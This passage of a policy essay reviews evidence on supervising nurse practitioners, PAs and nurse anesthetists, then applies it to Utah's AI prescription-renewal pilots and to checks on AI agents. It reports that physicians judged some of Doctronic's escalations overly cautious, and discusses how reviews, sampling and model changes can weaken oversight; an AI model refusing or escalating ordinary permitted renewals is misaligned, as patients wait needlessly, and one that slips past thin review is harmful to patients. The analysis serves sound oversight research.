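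Loosening supervision rules seems to lower prices. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent without detectably reducing infant deaths or malpractice premiums. PA laws have been studied much less. Timmons (2017) found that Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, spent at least 11 percent less per person on outpatient claims in states that let PAs prescribe controlled drugs. Those states still required physicians to supervise PAs, so the finding doesn't show what removing supervision would do.

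*Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (Markowitz and Smith, 2023) looked for harm directly, examining malpractice cases and official reports of disciplinary action as states granted nurse practitioners full practice authority. The results suggest no harm, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation. However, most injured patients never sue, so a modest rise in injuries would not show up in malpractice records.

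Among recent studies, Ahn's casts the most doubt on loosening the rules. It follows people in a national health survey through the law changes of 2010 to 2019. Patients with three or more chronic conditions shifted from physicians toward nurse practitioners. Doctors and nurses diagnosed more high blood pressure, diabetes and arthritis. But people rated their own health slightly lower, and the sickest patients went to the emergency room more often, which conflicts with Traczynski and Udalova's result. Hospital stays didn't change. Ahn can't say whether the nurse practitioners were finding diseases that others had missed, overdiagnosing or treating patients less well. Someone just diagnosed with diabetes might well report worse health, so the lower ratings are compatible with better care.

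### Why the two kinds of study can both be right

Chan and Chen found more preventable hospitalizations when patients saw nurse practitioners, while McMichael found fewer avoidable admissions when states gave nurse practitioners more freedom. The settings differ, but a simpler explanation is that some of a nurse practitioner's new patients would otherwise have seen a physician, and others would have seen nobody.

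Suppose that 1.25 percent of patients need a preventable hospital stay if they see a physician, 1.5 percent if they see a nurse practitioner, and 3 percent if they get no care. The 3 percent is invented, while the gap of 0.25 points is Chan and Chen's. Let *x* be the share of the nurse practitioner's new patients who would otherwise go without care. Each of them gains 1.5 points and each of the others loses 0.25, so the law does more good than harm when

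1.5*x* > 0.25(1 − *x*)

which is true when *x* is more than about 14 percent. If more than one new patient in seven would have gone without care, hospitalizations fall even though the nurse practitioner is slightly worse than a physician.

The benefits in the law studies may therefore come mostly from better access to care. That is a good reason to change the law where there are too few clinicians, but it does little to justify ending supervision at a city hospital with plenty of physicians.

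### The dispute over anesthesia

In anesthesia, the studies conflict, and each profession has helped pay for the one it prefers. Medicare normally requires a physician to supervise a nurse anesthetist, but that physician can be the operating surgeon, who can take responsibility for the anesthetic but can hardly watch it while operating. Since 2001, governors have been able to opt their states out of this requirement.

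Silber and colleagues (2000) studied Medicare claims for 217,440 patients who had general or orthopedic surgery in Pennsylvania between 1991 and 1994. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they found about 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients when no anesthesiologist had given or directed the anesthetic. Complications were equally common in both groups, but patients with complications were more likely to die in the group without an anesthesiologist. The researchers suggested that anesthesiologists help rescue patients when complications occur.

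The American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies anesthesiologists, partly funded the study. Nurse anesthetists pointed out that the group without an anesthesiologist included patients for whom Medicare had no anesthesia bill, so nobody could tell from the claims who had looked after them. Medicare's administrators concluded in 2001 that the study couldn't show how nurse anesthetists performed with or without a physician's supervision.

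The effect is also suspiciously large. Using death certificates, Li and colleagues (2009) estimated about eight anesthesia-related deaths per million surgical discharges from US hospitals. Silber and colleagues found 2,500 extra deaths per million, around 300 times as many. Death certificates miss some cases, and Silber's patients were older than average, but mistakes with the anesthetic can't plausibly explain that many extra deaths. Either anesthesiologists prevent many deaths from surgical complications, as Silber and colleagues believe, or the hospitals that used anesthesiologists were better in ways the claims data didn't include.

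Fourteen states had opted out of the supervision requirement by 2005. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) examined Medicare records from 1999 to 2005 and found no evidence that deaths or complications rose as a result. They recommended ending the requirement everywhere. The nurse anesthetists' association funded the study.

Anesthesiologists objected to the billing codes the study relied on. One code means that a nurse anesthetist worked without medical direction, but a department may also use it when an anesthesiologist took part but didn't meet one of Medicare's conditions for the direction fee. Miller, Abouleish and Halzack (2016) found that many hospitals that billed only under this code had anesthesiologists on staff. The share of cases billed as solo nurse anesthetist work also rose by similar amounts in states that opted out and states that didn't. Opting out changed the law but seems to have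 had little effect on who was in the operating room.

A Cochrane review by Lewis and colleagues (2014), funded by Britain's public health research agency, found no randomized trials. It included six observational studies of more than 1.5 million patients and concluded that the evidence couldn't show whether either kind of provider was safer. The review is less open to suspicion than the studies it covers, but it relied on the same flawed records. The reviewers were probably right not to conclude more. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of Li and colleagues' estimated anesthesia death rate, a study would need nearly three million patients in each group.

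The Department of Veterans Affairs seems to have been cautious too. *The Quality of Care Provided by Advanced Practice Nurses*, an evidence brief by the VA Evidence-based Synthesis Program, found no differences in health status, quality of life, deaths or hospitalizations, but warned that the evidence couldn't rule them out. When the department let nurse practitioners practice independently in 2016, it excluded nurse anesthetists, mainly because it had no shortage of anesthesiologists.

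Burns and colleagues found that patients did worse when one anesthesiologist covered more rooms, which suggests that an anesthesiologist's attention matters. A legal requirement that a surgeon can satisfy by signing a form may matter much less.

### What the studies could have missed

Case mix is the most obvious problem for studies that compare practitioners with physicians. An analysis of 368,481 Veterans Affairs patients, described in the American College of Physicians' *Diabetes outcomes similar when primary care provided by NPs, PAs, or physicians* (2018), found no significant differences in blood sugar, blood pressure or cholesterol, but the patients were not assigned at random. In Chan and Chen's emergency departments, adjusting for everything in the patients' records shrank the nurse practitioners' apparent cost advantage from 30 percent to 10 percent. That removed only part of the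 bias, since the schedule-based method then showed a cost disadvantage.

The bias may be smaller in primary care. Chan and Chen describe a study by Currie and Zhang (2025) as a notable exception to the weak research there. It found that nurse practitioners and PAs at Veterans Affairs may do no worse than physicians. However, almost all of its data come from before 2017, when most of these nurse practitioners and PAs worked under physician oversight, so its results can't show that supervision is unnecessary.

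Billing records cause a different error because they can credit a PA's visit to a physician. *California's Physician Assistants* (Bates, Spetz and Werts, 2018) explains that "incident to" billing lets a clinic charge for a PA's visit under the physician's number. Clinics have a reason to do this because Medicare pays more for these visits. Suppose a PA and a physician each see 1,000 patients, with bad outcomes for 4 percent of the PA's patients and 2 percent of the physician's. If the clinic bills half of the PA's visits under the physician's number, the physician appears to have 1,500 patients and a rate of 2.7 percent, which makes the gap between the two look a third smaller than it is. If a new law leads clinics to bill under the practitioner's own number, the records will show a surge in independent visits even if nobody's work has changed.

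Loosening the rules changed practice, but supervision was often nominal before the law changed, and consultation often continued afterwards. *State full practice authority regulations and nurse practitioner practice autonomy* (Slade, DePriest and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 20,830 nurse practitioners. Those in states with full practice authority were twice as likely to have no collaborating physician and more than twice as likely to work in a clinic with no physician on site. Differences on four other measures of autonomy were smaller. Some nurse practitioners already worked without a physician nearby where the law required an agreement, and others kept a collaborator the law no longer required. The gap was larger in states where the law was more than ten years old, so a study that stops after two years may capture only the early effect.

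This dilutes any effect, good or bad. Suppose nurse practitioners provide a quarter of a state's primary care, a new law ends real oversight for one in five of them, and losing it raises their rate of harm by 20 percent. The state's overall rate then rises by 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 percent, which no study of state averages would reliably detect. A legislator may reasonably be satisfied with that, because 1 percent is the law's effect on the state. But a clinic about to remove a supervisor who reads every chart needs to know that harm rises by 20 percent among practitioners who lose real oversight.

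One way to avoid the dilution is to compare nurse practitioners with each other. According to *Recent evidence of nurse practitioner outcomes*, a summary posted by a nurses' association, Perloff and colleagues (2019) found no link between how strict a state's law was and the quality of nurse practitioners' primary care. This comparison is closer to the right one, but nurse practitioners who choose to work in strict states may differ from those who don't.

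Researchers disagree about which states have changed their laws. McMichael counts a state as restricted if it requires either supervision or collaboration, and told the regulators that the nurse practitioners' association classifies some states differently. Ahn's table lists Colorado as independent from 2010, with a note that the effect was debatable because the law still required thousands of hours of mentorship. If some of the states counted as changing their laws barely loosened supervision, the estimated effect shrinks again.

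Small studies of rare outcomes can produce dramatic results by chance. Patel, Hogshire and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective Cohort Study of the Impact of Nurse Practitioners*, compared 263 hospital patients who had both a nurse practitioner and a physician with 119 who had only a physician. Two patients died in the first group and eight in the second, so the odds of death were about 90 percent lower with a nurse practitioner. Hardly any medical treatment works that well. The result depends on only ten deaths, and another eight months could have produced the opposite one.

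A company that wants to reduce the checks on an AI agent could avoid many of these problems, because it controls the work. This is an inference from the clinical studies. The company should compare the same version of the agent with and without the check, because comparing the agent with employees wouldn't measure the check's effect. It could assign tasks at random to each arrangement and record whether the reviewer read or changed anything, to learn how much real oversight it is removing. People who don't know which tasks had the check should grade the results, then look again weeks later for errors that surface slowly. The company should also count the tasks that the stricter check delays or prevents. Because serious errors are so rare, finding no difference would justify looser checks only on work where a single mistake does little damage.

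### What the rules cost and who benefits

Where physicians charge for supervision, nurse practitioners have to pay even if the physician does nothing. Suppose the fee is $1,000 a month and a clinic keeps $50 from each visit after its other expenses. The clinic then needs 20 visits a month just to cover the fee. Careful chart review by the physician gives the clinic some value in return, but the law usually requires an agreement without any check on the quality of that review.

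The larger harm is that some patients get no care. A clinic can't open if no physician in the county will sign the required agreement, and a cap on PAs can keep it from hiring. Bates and colleagues report that an executive at MinuteClinic, a chain of clinics in drugstores, named such caps as one of the biggest obstacles to using PAs. Patients who go without care don't appear in a comparison of supervised and unsupervised practitioners, so the comparison may leave out the most serious harm a rule does.

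Kleiner and colleagues found that limits on nurse practitioners' prescribing raised physicians' earnings and lowered nurse practitioners'. Physicians' safety concerns may still be sincere, but because they gain from the rules, nobody should rely on their judgement alone. They may also have less to lose from looser rules than they think. AONL's *Study: NPs increase access to care, do not reduce demand for physicians* reports that looser laws expanded access for Medicare patients without reducing physicians' services or payments. In those states, nurse practitioners also cost Medicare more, which complicates the claim that independence saves money.

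Both sides cite evidence selectively. The American Medical Association's *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED* takes its title from one of Chan and Chen's least favorable results, though the AMA also printed Chan's warning that many nurse practitioners outperform many physicians. AANP's *Quality of Nurse Practitioner Practice* lists many studies, most of which favor nurse practitioners. Groups that oppose licensing rules in general have also joined the debate, including the Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), which maps the states that still require agreements.

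Employers' financial interest gets less attention. Chan pointed out in the AMA interview that a health system knows exactly what it pays its clinicians but may not bear the cost when a patient returns to the hospital, and may even earn money from the visit. Such a system could save on wages by replacing physicians with nurse practitioners while insurers and patients pay for any extra hospital stays, so it would have little reason to find out whether supervision prevents those stays.

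### The main studies compared

| Study | Design | What changed | Result | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mundinger and colleagues | Randomized trial, 1,316 patients | Nurse practitioner or physician | Similar health after six months | Delegating follow-up care in a setting like this one |
| Cochrane (primary care) | Review of 18 randomized trials | Nurse or doctor | Probably similar or better health | Nurses in primary care, often with a doctor available for advice |
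| Chan and Chen | Quasi-random assignment, 1.1 million visits | Unsupervised nurse practitioner or physician | Longer stays, higher costs, more preventable hospitalizations | An average gap in emergency care, not a benefit from supervision |
| Traczynski and Udalova | States before and after law changes | End of required oversight | More checkups, less emergency room use | Better access after independence |
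| Alexander and Schnell | States before and after law changes | Independent prescribing | Better mental health, fewer related deaths | Benefits where psychiatrists are scarce |
| Kleiner and colleagues | States with changing laws | Limits on nurse practitioners | Limits raise checkup prices by 3–16% | Rules cost money, with no visible gain in safety |
| McMichael | States before and after law changes | Full practice authority | Fewer admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure | Benefits for conditions that need regular care |
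| Ahn | States before and after law changes | Full practice authority | More diagnoses, slightly worse self-rated health | Sicker patients use nurse practitioners more; effect on health unclear |
| Markowitz and Smith | States before and after law changes | Full practice authority | No sign of harm in malpractice and disciplinary records | No large rise in recorded harm |
| Silber and colleagues | Adjusted comparison of Medicare claims | Anesthesiologist involved or not | 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 without one | A possible benefit from anesthesiologists; cause uncertain |
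| Dulisse and Cromwell | States before and after opting out | End of Medicare's supervision requirement | No rise in deaths or complications | Opting out did no visible harm, perhaps because practice changed little |
| Lewis and colleagues | Review of six observational studies | Physician or non-physician anesthesia | No conclusion possible | Neither side's claim about safety |

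## AI systems supervised like clinicians: the Utah prescription pilots

Utah has begun to supervise AI systems with rules much like those for clinicians. In January 2026 it let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions, with physicians checking every decision at first and fewer later. The state has since made similar agreements with Legion Health and Nolla Health. These pilots are the closest thing so far to a test of whether supervision rules made for people work for AI systems, though only Doctronic's has produced results.

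Utah law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company while the state collects data.

### The Doctronic agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise, it asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.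 It then approves the renewal or sends the case to a physician.

The formulary's 192 entries range from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A clinician has already prescribed the drug, so someone has already made a diagnosis, the step that worried Leng most about British PAs.

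A case can reach a physician in three ways. The patient can ask for one at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI system issued the renewal, can refer the case to a Doctronic physician. The system must escalate a case if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can catch some problems that the system misses, but they may lack the information to catch others. A patient on a blood thinner may not know that black stools are a sign of bleeding, and a pharmacist probably sees the prescription but not the conversation behind it.

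Physicians' checks then loosen in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives the prescription.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, and the company analyzes escalated cases every quarter.

Two published accounts differ from the signed agreement. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10 percent sample in the second phase. The signed terms are more reliable. The parties can change them only in writing, and a letter the state sent three months after the launch, Utah Department of Commerce's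 *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), also describes clinician review soon after issue in the second phase and random sampling only in the third.

The difference matters for the riskier drugs. The formulary has nine classes, so requiring 250 renewals per class would mean 2,250 approvals before the system finished the first phase. Five of the 192 entries are in the class for blood thinners and similar drugs. If patients requested every entry equally often, six or seven of the first 250 requests would involve that class. If the phase required only 250 renewals in total, the system could finish it with almost no record on some of the drugs most likely to cause serious harm.

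The agreement also leaves out some limits that clinical rules contain. It sets no deadline for reviewing prescriptions after they are issued, whereas Massachusetts gave physicians 96 hours to review a PA's prescription for a tightly controlled drug. It also doesn't limit how many cases a physician may review in an hour. It calls for measuring the concordance rate, the share of decisions on which the physician agrees with the system, but doesn't set a rate that the system must reach.

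Each renewal still carries a physician's name. The state agreed not to discipline that physician for relying on the system if the physician acts only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A co-signature normally identifies a clinician who will answer for the order, but here the licensing authority has given up its own power to hold the clinician accountable, although injured patients can still sue.

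### Legion and Nolla

The later pilots cover narrower work. Legion's system renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, according to a comparison by the Utah Department of Commerce. It can't renew antipsychotics or controlled substances, including benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). Unlike the other two, Nolla's system may issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that it covers only creams and other topical treatments for acne, and excludes severe cases.

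| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Renewals from a list of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Physician approves each case before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, with daily reviews |
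| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |

Legion's system must agree with physicians in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The second test is much harder because it allows at most nine disagreements. A system that disagreed with its reviewers 1 percent of the time would usually pass the first test but would pass the second only about 46 percent of the time. It makes sense to demand more in the second test, since patients may already be taking the drug when the physician reads the case.

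Legion's triggers are also better defined. Its system must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The Doctronic agreement refers more vaguely to clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds". A regulator can test a named trigger by, for example, having someone pose as a pregnant patient, but it is harder to test whether a system recognizes complexity.

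Nolla has the shortest period of prior approval even though its system makes the most open-ended decision. The limits on treatment partly justify the shorter period. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from preapproved treatments. A mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner. The remaining risk is that the patient has something other than acne. Even if the first 100 cases contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3 percent.

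### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published about five months of Doctronic's results, based on a small sample. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. One or the other found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. When the system didn't recommend renewal, physicians considered it overly cautious 31 percent of the time, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

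| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| System recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| System escalated the case, and the physician considered this appropriate | 193 |
| System escalated the case, and the physician considered this overly cautious | 87 |

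The 22 renewals in the third row are the most worrying. They aren't necessarily mistakes, because a missing laboratory result might have been normal. But working alone, the system would have issued all 22, and a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent would probably have included only one or two.

The 87 overly cautious escalations took some of physicians' time and made patients wait. This is a less serious kind of error, and the state welcomed it in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, though the existing results would then describe an earlier version.

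About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of its disagreements with physicians worse than "minor-to-moderate" on a published risk scale. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

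### What agreement with a physician can show

Both Doctronic's 91 percent and the more generous 97 percent would fail Legion's 98 percent test. But *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another.

This limits how high a concordance rate can go. Suppose each physician makes the right decision with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two physicians agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is

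*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If *a* is 95 percent, two physicians agree 90.5 percent of the time, close to the figure in Utah. An AI system that is always right would agree with a physician only when the physician is right, so its concordance rate would be 95 percent. It would pass Legion's 250-case test about one time in 200.

A system could still pass if the cases were so clear that physicians almost always agreed, which may be true of stable patients on common antidepressants. It could also pass because reviewers accepted whatever it recommended. Physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues often approved faulty drafts, so a threshold set above physicians' agreement with each other may reward inattentive reviewing. The requirement would be more convincing if Legion's physicians made their own decisions before seeing the system's.

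Doctronic's 97 percent figure has a different problem. A second physician reviewed a recommendation only when the first hadn't accepted it, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91 percent that the first accepted, they would probably have disagreed with some of them.

The second physicians accepted only about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, compared with about 91 percent in ordinary cases. If the first physicians' doubts had been random, the two shares should have been about the same. The doubts therefore seem to have been partly about real features of the cases, unless the second physicians were more careful because they knew a colleague had hesitated.

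Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the system had asked the right questions, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If it didn't ask a patient on a blood thinner about recent falls, both the system and the physician would miss a fall that could make the renewal unsafe. The British reviewers who rated PAs' consultations more favorably from written records than from video may also have missed problems that the records left out.

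The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They may well have been honest, but they knew their employer needed good results to move to the next phase. The state has started an independent evaluation. It could be much more informative if outside physicians interview some of the patients themselves and decide without seeing the system's recommendation.

### The dispute with the medical board

On April 20, before the results came out, physicians on the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a state advisory board, called for Utah to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to consider side effects, interactions, the dose and whether the drug still works, and that patients who miss this review may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

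Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that patients' medical situations have changed after six months. A refill request is sometimes the only reason a clinician hears from a patient.

The state refused the next day. In a Utah Department of Commerce letter, the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting, but invited its members to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

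The state had a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but that reason applies only to the first phase. The board was mainly worried about renewals without a physician's assessment, and after 250 patients, if the state is satisfied, physicians will no longer have to approve renewals before they are issued. The letter includes a promise that the system will have to show consistent safety first, but no numerical threshold.

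In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) answered the clinical objections in more detail. It noted that ordinary renewals often get little attention, since a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some of Doctronic's patients might otherwise run out of medicine. As with nurse practitioners, the pilot could do more good than harm even if the system is somewhat worse than an attentive physician.

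The memo acknowledges the weakness of this comparison. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, while Doctronic's system has only the conversation and the prescription record. A full medical history also helps most in long-term illness, because kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the last visit.

The office's argument about the formulary is less convincing. It describes the formulary as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and concludes that requiring access to medical records would add only modest protection. Yet in the same memo it mentions kidney tests for people taking metformin, a diabetes drug on the formulary, and liver tests for people taking statins, several of which are also on it.

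The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and record the reasons of those who decline. It also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Flecainide would come off the formulary.
- Patients on three blood-thinning drugs would answer questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician review twice a year after that.
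- The system could not renew short courses of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone would have to see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

These changes would make part of the formulary more like a clinical protocol. A bare list permits a drug for any patient who already takes it, whereas the proposed rules depend on the patient's condition and bring in a physician after a fixed time, whether or not the system detects a problem. The board and critics in pharmacy failed to stop the pilot, but they seem to have improved it considerably.

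The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. Courts haven't yet decided who is liable when such a system makes a mistake, as the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI.

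In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that concordance rates alone don't establish safety. It said an evaluation should also look for missed problems, wrongly denied refills and unequal effects on underserved patients. The first results fall far short of this demanding standard.

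### Later in 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 24, 2025, and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The system didn't go live until January, so more than two months of the first term passed before the pilot had any patients.

The State of Utah slides list changes since the launch, including one drug removed from the formulary, new requirements for medical records and clearer terms on liability. The AI office has set up a joint working group with the board and an advisory group that includes Mello, who had criticized the pilot in a medical journal. It has also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

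Nolla's one-year pilot runs until October 5, 2027. By October 2026 the state had also approved August AI, whose system will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, whose system will design pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither pilot had started.

Utah can waive its own rules but not those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether Nolla's system is a device that needs FDA permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

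### Diagnostic AI under physicians

Researchers have also tested AI on the harder job of diagnosis, with a physician making the final decision. Google's AMIE is a conversational system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi and colleagues tested a version that could take a patient's history but couldn't give individual medical advice. It wrote a summary with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, which a primary care physician reviewed later, before anything went to the patient.

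The researchers compared the AI with nurse practitioners and PAs, and with a separate group of primary care physicians, all working under the same restrictions. Actors played the patients in 60 text-based scenarios. The AI gathered better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after physician review were also better. Supervision took the physicians less time than full consultations took in earlier work.

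The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients by text while avoiding all advice. The researchers acknowledged that the study probably underestimated them. The actors also described symptoms from a script, whereas real patients may forget or hide something. Still, the arrangement resembles the British draft protocol for PAs and has the same weakness, because the physician sees only what the interviewer asked about and recorded.

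Breast cancer screening offers stronger evidence. In a Swedish trial, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 80,033 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest ones and one read the rest, with the AI's findings available. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings.

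Some of the extra cancers detected could have been harmless, so the researchers also followed the women for two years. In the trial's final results, published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. Because this outcome doesn't depend on whether a radiologist agreed with the AI, it is much better evidence than a concordance rate. The trial also assigned supervision by risk. If Utah did something similar, physicians might read every blood thinner renewal but only a small sample of vitamin renewals.

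### Proposals to license clinical AI

Some researchers want to go further and license AI systems as if they were clinicians. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed this in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. In the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, he says Utah has in effect already given a medical license to something that isn't human.

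Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out a fuller plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of an AI system in a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision, like a resident, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. Finally, it would get a license for a defined scope in that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone. The license would last a year or two, and a new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would oversee the system.

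Utah's pilots resemble the middle of this plan, but they start with prescribing, which Bergman's example would leave to a clinician. They also give developers more influence over the standards. Doctronic wrote the safety protocol that became part of its agreement, though the state's reviewers asked for changes. As evidence of competence, the company cited a study of 500 urgent care visits that its founders co-wrote with others. The system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. The study didn't test renewals. Bressman argues that states should set clear standards themselves instead of leaving the terms to developers.

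The exam is probably the weakest part of the licensing plan. A person who passes a medical exam has also spent years with patients, and can almost certainly do many simple things that the exam doesn't cover. Kelly and colleagues found that AI models still fail some questions that people find easy, so a high score is less reassuring for a model than for a person. The supervised period is meant to reveal such gaps, but doing so would require better measures than agreement with the supervising physician.

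Performance in one place may not carry over to another, either. Bergman cites a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning that good reports from a vendor don't guarantee good results for a hospital's own patients, so Bergman wants every health system to test a licensed AI locally. According to TechTarget, Mello is also concerned that vendors could significantly change a system after its approval with much less scrutiny. A license that expires every year or two would help only if renewal involved new tests.

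A more basic dispute is whether AI should work independently at all. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it. Bergman replies that AI assistants can help existing clinicians treat only so many more patients, and that a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians requires systems that do some of the work alone. That argument is strong in a county with no doctor but weaker in a city where patients could see one next week, so it might make sense for a license to allow more independence where doctors are scarce.

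Utah hasn't committed to licensing. The slides for its medical board list four long-term possibilities: AI that works in collaboration with a physician, a license that follows a monitered "digital residency", approval through clinical trials, and continuous oversight of each model in use. A trial would best address the weakness in the current results, because it could compare how many patients ran out of medicine, had a serious side effect or went to the hospital under each arrangement.

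## Where AI agents differ from supervised clinicians

The Utah pilots treat an AI system much like a new junior clinician, but clinical supervision depends on facts about people that the rules seldom mention. A PA is the same person from one month to the next, has different blind spots from other PAs, usually accepts supervision, and can lose a license. An AI agent may lack all of these features, although it is much easier to test, record and stop than a person. Most conclusions about how supervision should change are inferences.

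### When the model changes

A clinician's record is useful because people usually change slowly. A company can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions overnight, while the agent keeps its name and permissions.

Even a small adjustment can make an old record misleading. Doctronic mentioned to Fierce Healthcare a tuning that would make its system approve more renewals. Physicians had considered 87 of the system's 280 escalations overly cautious. Suppose the tuning led the system to approve half of those 87, but also 10 percent of the 193 cases it was right to escalate. The system would then approve about 63 more requests, including about 19 that it should have escalated. Before the change, neither physician accepted 22 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 3.1 percent. Afterwards, about 41 of 783 would be unacceptable, or 5.2 percent.

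Those tuning percentages are invented, but any change that makes the system less cautious mainly affects borderline cases. The old record contains no approvals of those cases, so it can't show how safe they are. It can't show how safe new kinds of work are either. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its formulary once the system has proven safe, but a good record on tablets wouldn't show that the system is safe with injectables.

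After changing an agent, a company can run the new version on stored cases before deciding whether to start the agent's record again. Starting again after every change would discourage companies from fixing faults. If the old version was wrong in a share *e* of the stored cases and the new version decides differently in a share *c*, the new version's error rate on those cases is at most *e* + *c*, even if every change was for the worse. With 1,000 stored cases, a 1 percent error rate and five changed decisions, the new rate is at most 1.5 percent, and a reviewer has to read only the five changed cases. If 150 decisions changed, the company should start the record again. The method doesn't work if the new version asks patients different questions, because the stored conversations contain answers only to the old ones.

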